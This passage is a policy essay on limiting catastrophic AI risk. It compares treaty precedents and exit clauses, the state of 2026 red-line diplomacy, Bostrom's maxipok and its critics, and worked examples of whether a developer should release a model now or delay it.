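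Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years without agreeing on a definition. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that at the 2025 talks in Geneva, China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most states wanted to delete it, partly because a rule about lethal weapons might not cover those that only injure people or damage property. Governments also disagreed about whether a weapon must identify targets, as well as select and attack them, to meet the definition. India, Japan and Singapore said it must, so that the talks would not extend to guided missiles. Bruun and colleagues think these disputes reflect each state's interest in which weapons a future rule would cover.

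Most states at the talks endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and 42 said they were ready to negotiate from the current draft. But the group works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement.

Verification may be even harder. The campaign proposes an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It also points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. That total excludes any weapons that states did not declare. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the convention's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in 2017. The Biological Weapons Convention, another of the campaign's precedents, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for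 years after joining it.

A dangerous model is easier to hide than a stockpile of nerve agent, because it is a set of files that people can copy. Martin and Kelly (2026) still argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check. This seems most plausible for rules about practices, because an inspector can find out whether a company tested a model before release more easily than whether the model will ever deceive its users. Ciriacy-Wantrup also preferred to define the safe minimum standard by practices. However, a company could complete every required test and still release a model that crossed a red line.

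### Forgone benefits and the ozone treaty

Some people object that strict limits would delay valuable discoveries. The Future of Life Institute replies that developers can build controllable tools for particular problems in health and energy without building superintelligence. If such tools are nearly as useful as superintelligence, the prohibition would do little harm, but if they are much less useful, many people could die waiting for cures. Neither the institute nor its critics can yet show how useful the tools would be.

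The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is probably the most successful treaty on the campaign's list. It also allows exceptions that take cost into account. Members could permit continued production of a banned chemical if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and no technically and economically feasible alternative existed. Asthma inhalers qualified for years. For the pesticide methyl bromide, members could consider whether farmers faced "significant market disruption".

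These exceptions resemble Bishop's, and the procedure resembles the one Randall and Farmer proposed. A government had to apply, technical experts reviewed the request, and the members decided together. The treaty succeeded despite the exceptions, so a strict limit doesn't always need to be absolute. But the precedent has limited relevance to loss of control, because a few thousand tonnes of gas for inhalers only slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery, whereas one uncontrollable AI system might cause a catastrophe.

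### The exit clauses

Each of the binding arms-control and ozone treaties that the campaign cites lets members leave.

| Treaty | How a state can leave | What it may do as a member |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months' notice, if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests | Use nuclear energy peacefully; five states may also have nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Same as above | Keep germs and toxins for protective or other peaceful purposes |
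| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days' notice, on the same grounds | Use toxic chemicals for industry, medicine, research and protection, among other purposes |
| Montreal Protocol | One year's notice, after four years of obligations | Seek exemptions for essential or critical uses |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Six months' notice, but it stays bound until any armed conflict it is in has ended | Keep a few mines for training in detection and clearance |
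| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Twelve months' notice, on grounds of "extraordinary events", with the same rule about armed conflict | No exception for nuclear weapons |

A state that invokes "extraordinary events" to leave a treaty has to explain them, but it decides for itself whether they justify leaving. Unlike an applicant for an exemption through the ordinary route of the US Endangered Species Act, it doesn't need approval. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia. They had decided, in effect, that the burden of keeping the limit had become unacceptably large.

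An AI treaty with a similar clause would therefore be absolute only for the states that stayed in it. The notice period would give other countries time to respond, but possibly not enough. A country without a nuclear programme usually needs years to build a bomb, but a government that had already trained a prohibited model could deploy it on the day its notice expired. Negotiators could omit the exit clause, but some governments would then probably refuse to join.

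Other countries may refuse to join in any case. The campaign replies that smaller countries created the Mine Ban Treaty and the nuclear prohibition treaty without the largest military powers. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear treaty, so it has not directly limited any country's arsenal. An AI treaty without the United States and China would similarly leave out the countries where companies train most of the leading models.

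The Montreal Protocol handled this problem better by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. This gave them a reason to join, and eventually every country did. Members of an AI treaty might likewise refuse to sell advanced chips to nonmembers, though this would work only if the main chip producers joined.

### Where things stood in December 2026

The campaign had placed much of its hope in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum. At its launch, Baerbock (2025) explained that the forum was intended to give every country a voice (*Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*). The organisers wanted the first session to produce a document defining red lines. Governments held that session in Geneva in July 2026 (UN News, 2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told delegates that an experiment was under way on their societies "without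 a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). In November, he was still urging governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI.

In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but the United States and China did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*).

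The American government has relied on voluntary commitments. In September, President Trump and several technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation. Six companies have agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor could make it harder for a company to hide that it had broken its own limit, but the company could still change the limit.

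On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). His deadline is almost a year later than the campaign's. In early December, less than four weeks before the campaign's deadline, governments had not reached the agreement it wanted. The campaign had also suggested a more modest goal for the end of 2026, a UN resolution or a joint statement by ministers that would open negotiations.

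A framework for managing risks could also permit much that a red line would forbid, depending on how governments wrote it. Guterres was stricter about nuclear weapons, telling the Security Council on 24 November that the decision to use them must rest "with human beings alone", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also repeated his call to start negotiating a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons.

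## Maxipok, and one decision judged by each rule

A red line forbids an action, whereas maxipok gives people a goal. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom advised anyone pursuing the impartial good (the good of everyone, whoever they are and whenever they live) to maximise the probability of an OK outcome. The rule has no threshold or exceptions, and it favours the available option least likely to end in existential catastrophe.

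### Why Bostrom put safety before speed

The argument behind maxipok dates from 2003, when Bostrom estimated the "astronomical waste" from leaving the energy of distant stars unused. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support an enormous number of worthwhile lives. Bostrom considered how much is lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own. Counting only biological humans, he calculated that each second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives.

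Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, even though this argument seems to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can cause or prevent last for years or decades. A catastrophe that stopped humanity from ever settling space would therefore lose far more than a delay would. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, a one-point cut in risk is worth 1 per cent of that future, or 10 million years.

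Under maxipok, a cost matters only if it changes the probability of an OK outcome. Suppose a ban on some AI models would cost a country $500 billion a year. That loss has no weight in itself, and maxipok has no equivalent of Bishop's exception for unacceptably large costs. But the loss would matter if it made a civilisation-ending war more likely. The risk that voters tire of the ban and elect a government that repeals it would also matter, which is close to Randall's reason for allowing an exception.

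Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb and meant it for people acting out of impersonal concern. Governments also have duties to the people who elect them. In a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley discuss an argument much like Bostrom's, which rests on the importance of the far future. They object that democratic governments cannot base their policy on it, because it would require humanity to reduce existential risk even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices.

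### The world government objection

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that maxipok can recommend the worse of two options even to someone who cares only about the long-term future. In their example, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at all future times.

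If a future without extinction or a world government is worth 1, refusing the world government has an expected value of 0.99. Accepting it guarantees survival but has an expected value of only 0.95. Maxipok recommends accepting it because doing so raises the chance of an OK outcome from 99 to 100 per cent. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, calls this "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

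MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action into two parts. Its existential impact is the change in the probability of survival, multiplied by what a surviving future would have been worth without the action. For the world government, this is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Its trajectory impact is the probability of survival with the action, multiplied by the change in what a surviving future is worth. For the world government, this is 1 × −0.05 = −0.05. The total is −0.04, but maxipok considers only the existential impact.

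Ignoring the trajectory impact would do little harm if nearly all possible futures were either almost worthless or extremely good, and if nobody could move them out of these two groups. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom had acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is more useful the closer this assumption is to being true. He also suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, since an immortal dictator, for instance, might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments.

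They reject two other defences of Dichotomy. The first is that value has an upper limit that any flourishing civilisation would come close to reaching. They answer that there seems to be no such limit on how bad things can get, so futures could still differ greatly. The second is that the best uses of resources are perhaps a thousand times better than any other likely use, so only a future devoted to them would be worth much. They are undecided whether this is true, but point out that different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If a group that uses its resources in the best way controls 30 per cent of all resources, the future would have roughly 30 per cent of its possible value, so it would be neither almost worthless nor nearly the best.

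MacAskill and Assadi's argument also holds only if changes short of catastrophe can last. Empires and ideologies have usually faded, which gives some reason to doubt this. They reply that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because a digital system can copy itself and check the copies against stored backups. They consider the chance that some values or institutions will become effectively permanent this century to be at least as high as the chance of extinction.

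A defender of maxipok can reply that one counterexample does not refute a rule of thumb, which should be judged by how often it guides people well compared with other rules they could realistically use. MacAskill and Assadi test a stronger claim, roughly that in the most important decisions, any action that is near-best overall is also near-best at reducing existential risk. Bostrom could give up that claim and still recommend his rule. Many of the permanent changes that worry MacAskill and Assadi might also ruin so much of the future that they would count as existential catastrophes, which maxipok already covers. Rival governments may also find it easier to agree not to destroy the world than to agree on which values should shape it.

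The reply is fair, but a rule of thumb is more useful if people know when to set it aside. The world government example suggests that one such case is an option that makes catastrophe slightly less likely but permanently changes who holds power. Some limits on AI could fit that description, such as giving one authority permanent control over all the world's computing power, but an ordinary year-long delay probably does not.

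### Release now or delay

The rules are easier to compare on a single decision. In this illustration, with invented figures, a developer has finished a powerful model. A future without catastrophe is worth 1, and a future with catastrophe is worth 0. A threshold forbids any release with more than a 0.8 per cent risk of existential catastrophe.

Releasing the model now carries a risk of 1.0 per cent. If the developer delays and improves its safeguards, the risk falls to 0.6 per cent, but the delay reduces the future's value by a fraction *c*.

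| | Release now | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Probability of an OK outcome | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Value of the future if there is no catastrophe | 1 | 1 − *c* |
| Expected value | 0.99 | 0.994 × (1 − *c*) |

Delay has the higher expected value if 0.994 × (1 − *c*) exceeds 0.99, so *c* must be below about 0.4 per cent. The other rules do not use this calculation.

| Rule | *c* is 0.1% | *c* is 1% | *c* is 20% |
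|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Delay | Release | Release |
| Maxipok | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| Absolute red line at 0.8% | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| Bishop's rule | Delay | Delay, unless people judge the cost unacceptable | Probably release |

Maxipok favours delay at any cost *c*, unless *c* is so large that humanity would lose most of its potential. The delay would then itself be an existential catastrophe.

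Maxipok and the red line give the same answer here, but they would give different answers for a safer model. Suppose releasing the model now carried a risk of 0.7 per cent, and a delay would reduce the risk to 0.69 per cent but lose 20 per cent of the future's value. The red line would permit release because 0.7 per cent is below the threshold, and so would Bishop's rule with its floor at the same level. Maxipok would still require the delay, because under maxipok no risk is low enough if a lower one is available.

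### What the delay costs, and to whom

If the only loss from a delay is time, expected value and maxipok will almost always agree. In a future lasting a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the total, and only a delay of about four million years would reach the break-even point of 0.4 per cent. A delay has to change what kind of future follows for *c* to be large enough to matter. For example, it might give an authoritarian government a 10 per cent chance of taking the lead in AI and permanently lowering the value of the future by 5 per cent. That would make *c* 0.5 per cent, which is just enough for expected value to favour release.

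The answer can be very different if only people alive today count. Bostrom (2026) takes this perspective in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years on average. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately would increase life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, *x* would have to be below about 33 per cent.

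Bostrom then supposes that waiting could make the launch safer. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts out very high and safety research makes slow progress. The delay is shorter if progress is very fast, because the danger soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

In the illustration, cutting the risk by 0.4 percentage points would save an expected 32 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people, assuming that the catastrophe would kill everyone. About 62 million people die each year. Under the extreme assumption that releasing the model would end all these deaths at once, a delay of more than about six months would lead to more deaths than it prevented. If the model would prevent one death in ten, a delay of up to five years could be worthwhile.

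Bostrom has not abandoned maxipok. He notes that the impersonal perspective, which also counts people who may live in the future, can justify very long delays, and he leaves that perspective for later work. But the two analyses show how much the case for maxipok depends on counting future people.

Bishop's rule depends on when a cost becomes unacceptable, which he left for society's institutions to decide. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, offers one possible way to judge this. He calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. At that rate, avoiding 0.4 percentage points of risk would be worth about $40,000 per person. In most of the scenarios he considers, it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if the welfare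 of future generations is given no weight. Shulman and Thornley likewise think that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes than they do now.

Using Jones's figure as the limit under Bishop's rule would invite Seidl and Tisdell's complaint that the exception had become ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It would also misread Bishop, who asked how much living people should give up for later generations. If a delay costs $30,000 per person and is worth $40,000 to people alive today, they give up nothing on balance. The figure therefore works better as a minimum for that limit. A cost below it is hard to call unacceptable, though people may still argue about how to share it. Deciding whether a higher cost is acceptable requires a judgement about what people today owe their descendants.

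### When rivals respond to the delay

Now suppose that rivals use the delay to catch up and release models with weaker safeguards. The total risk if the developer delays rises to 1.3 per cent, while the risk if it releases its model now is still 1.0 per cent. Maxipok now favours release, because a 99.0 per cent chance of an OK outcome is better than 98.7 per cent. Expected value also favours release, even if the delay has no other downside. The red line still forbids release, because a 1.0 per cent risk is above the threshold whatever the rivals do.

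Critics of the red line can say that obeying it makes everyone less safe. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, an extra 0.3 percentage points of risk amounts to 24 million expected deaths. Defenders of the red line can answer that a limit restrains nobody if each developer may cross it whenever others might. They can add that the rivals would be responsible for the extra danger. A deontologist reasons similarly when refusing to do wrong even to stop others doing worse. This argument about responsibility is a respectable reason for a person to refuse, but a less convincing reason for a government to prefer the more dangerous outcome.

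Bishop's rule gives no clear answer here, because neither option keeps the total risk below 0.8 per cent and the cost of protection is not the obstacle. As in a shared fishery, the natural response is to limit the rivals as well. If nobody can do that, the standard does not determine whether 1.0 per cent is a lesser breach than 1.3 per cent, though most people would presumably prefer the lower figure.

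Under maxipok, a developer should release its model once the estimated risk from delaying passes 1.0 per cent. A developer that estimates 0.9 per cent should wait, and one that estimates 1.1 per cent should release. The difference is well within the error of any such estimate, and a developer that wants to release has an obvious motive to choose the higher figure.

The developer may not know whether its rivals will speed up. Delaying carries a risk of 1.3 per cent if they do and 0.6 per cent if they do not. Maxipok favours delay if the chance that they speed up is below about 57 per cent, because the average risk from delaying is then below the 1.0 per cent risk from release. If delay also loses 0.1 per cent of the future's value, maximising expected value favours release once that chance exceeds about 43 per cent.

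Governments can influence that chance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a game between a leading country and a lagging one to study when both would stop developing superintelligence. Countries confident that superintelligence is possible are more inclined to race, while moderate doubt makes pausing rational under more conditions. A mutual pause also becomes stable as the winner's advantage shrinks, so an agreement to share the benefits might make rivals less likely to speed up. Maxipok would then favour delay again.

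If nobody can estimate the chance that rivals will speed up, the developer could minimise its worst regret. Delaying has a regret of 0.3 percentage points of risk if they speed up, because releasing would have been safer by that amount. Releasing has a regret of 0.4 points if they do not. Minimax regret therefore favours delay, if *c* is ignored. Minimax loss favours release, because the worst risk is 1.0 per cent from releasing and 1.3 per cent from delaying.

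*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) measures regret in the same way. It looks for the best fixed division of an AI developer's computing power when nobody knows how well safety research works. It considers thirteen possibilities and selects the division whose risk, in every one of them, is not far above the lowest that a better-informed regulator could have achieved. This is close to Palmini's version of the safe minimum standard, although the losses are probabilities of catastrophe rather than sums of money.

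### When nobody has the percentages

Even that use of regret requires figures such as 0.6 and 1.3 per cent, but Ciriacy-Wantrup designed the safe minimum standard for decisions where nobody has such figures.

Suppose experts can say only that releasing the model carries a risk of between 0.1 and 5 per cent, and that a delay would remove two-fifths of it. Under expected value, the highest *c* at which the delay is worthwhile then ranges from about 0.04 per cent, if the true risk is 0.1 per cent, to about 2 per cent, if it is 5 per cent. A threshold of 0.8 per cent is no easier to apply, because it falls inside the experts' range.

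Maxipok requires less information, since it depends only on which option carries the lower risk. If a delay removes two-fifths of the risk, maxipok favours delay whether the risk is 0.1 or 5 per cent. But if rivals might respond to the delay, nobody may know whether it would raise or lower the total risk, and maxipok then can't be applied without further estimates.

Under a safe minimum standard, the developer would have to show that the release stays clear of the danger zone. If it could not, it would wait, unless the losses from waiting were unacceptably large. The developer would not need a single best estimate of the risk.

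No author seems to have applied the safe minimum standard to AI by name, but several have proposed something close to it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on international law, applies legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which he meant for dangers to which nobody can assign probabilities. It argues that the worst harms AI could cause would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of the danger. It also cites a European ruling that authorities must put the protection of health, safety and the environment ahead of economic interests, which resembles a floor more than a routine weighing of costs.

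The nearest precedent is probably Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which builds on economists' models of environmental catastrophe. Gan considers a regulator that makes two promises. The first is to cap the chance of catastrophe in any month. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has suggested a limit of this kind, such as 1 per cent a month for each company. The second promise is that no advance in AI will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival has no time to overtake.

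The regulator does not know how much safety research reduces the danger, so both promises have to hold for every possibility it cannot rule out. In Gan's scenario, whose figures are judgements rather than measurements, full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the regulator cannot rule out that safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can guarantee that both promises are kept.

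If the regulator can rule out safety research being less than 69 per cent as productive as assumed, a developer can keep both. It first spends a year using all its computing power for safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can develop new models at the original pace with an eighth of its capacity and use the rest for more safety research. Even at 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' AI services. Gan leaves the question open between 57 and 69 per cent.

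The ceiling corresponds to the floor in a safe minimum standard, and the deadline sets a fixed limit on one kind of cost, delay. Ciriacy-Wantrup assumed that a floor would cost little to maintain. Gan finds that a ceiling on AI risk can be maintained at an acceptable cost only if safety research is productive enough. When the regulator cannot meet both the ceiling and the deadline, Gan concludes that it must relax one of them unless safety research improves or the final model becomes less dangerous, but does not say which. Bishop's exception would allow the regulator to relax the ceiling if the delay became too costly, whereas an absolute red line would require it to give up the deadline.

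Gan also points out that a monthly ceiling only loosely limits the total danger. A developer that stayed at the scenario's ceiling for the full 30 months would have a 77 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A threshold for each release has the same weakness. If a company released ten models that each carried an independent risk of 0.8 per cent, every release would comply, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 7.7 per cent. Anyone applying maxipok would have to consider the combined risk of the whole series.

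### What opens each exception

The table compares what would allow someone to exceed a limit under each rule. Not every entry is strictly a cost override. OpenAI's exception depends on a rival's conduct, and the European one depends on a listed purpose. Maxipok and expected value contain no limits of their own, so their rows show when they would favour breaking a limit set by someone else.

| Rule | What opens the exception | Whose cost counts | Who decides | What they must show |
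|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop's safe minimum standard | An unacceptably large social cost of protection | Society's | Society's established institutions | That the cost is too much to ask of people today |
| Endangered Species Act, ordinary route | No reasonable alternative, and benefits that clearly outweigh those of saving the species | The public's | A committee of officials, with at least five votes | That the project passes every test, after a formal hearing |
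| Endangered Species Act, security route | A finding that national security requires it | Nobody has to count any cost | The Defense Secretary | Only that the Secretary made the finding |
| OpenAI's competitor clause | A rival's release of a dangerous model with weaker safeguards | The clause does not mention cost | The company's leadership | That the rival's release changed the risks, and that weaker requirements add no meaningful risk overall |
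| Anthropic's Risk Reports | A judgement that the benefits justify the risks | The world's, as Anthropic estimates it | Executives, and in some cases the board and the Trust | A written justification, with more detail if it relies on competitors' risks |
| EU rule on live facial recognition | One of three listed purposes, if national law allows it | Possible victims', weighed against the rights of the people scanned | A judge or an independent authority | That this particular search is strictly necessary |
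| Red line "under any circumstances" | Nothing, though a treaty may let a state leave | Nobody's | Nobody, while the state remains a member | Nothing would be enough |
| Maxipok | A lower risk of existential catastrophe from breaking the limit than from keeping it | Costs count only if they change that risk | Whoever applies the rule | Which option is less likely to end in catastrophe |
| Expected value | A higher expected value from breaking the limit | Everyone's, in principle | Whoever makes the calculation | A probability and a value for each outcome |
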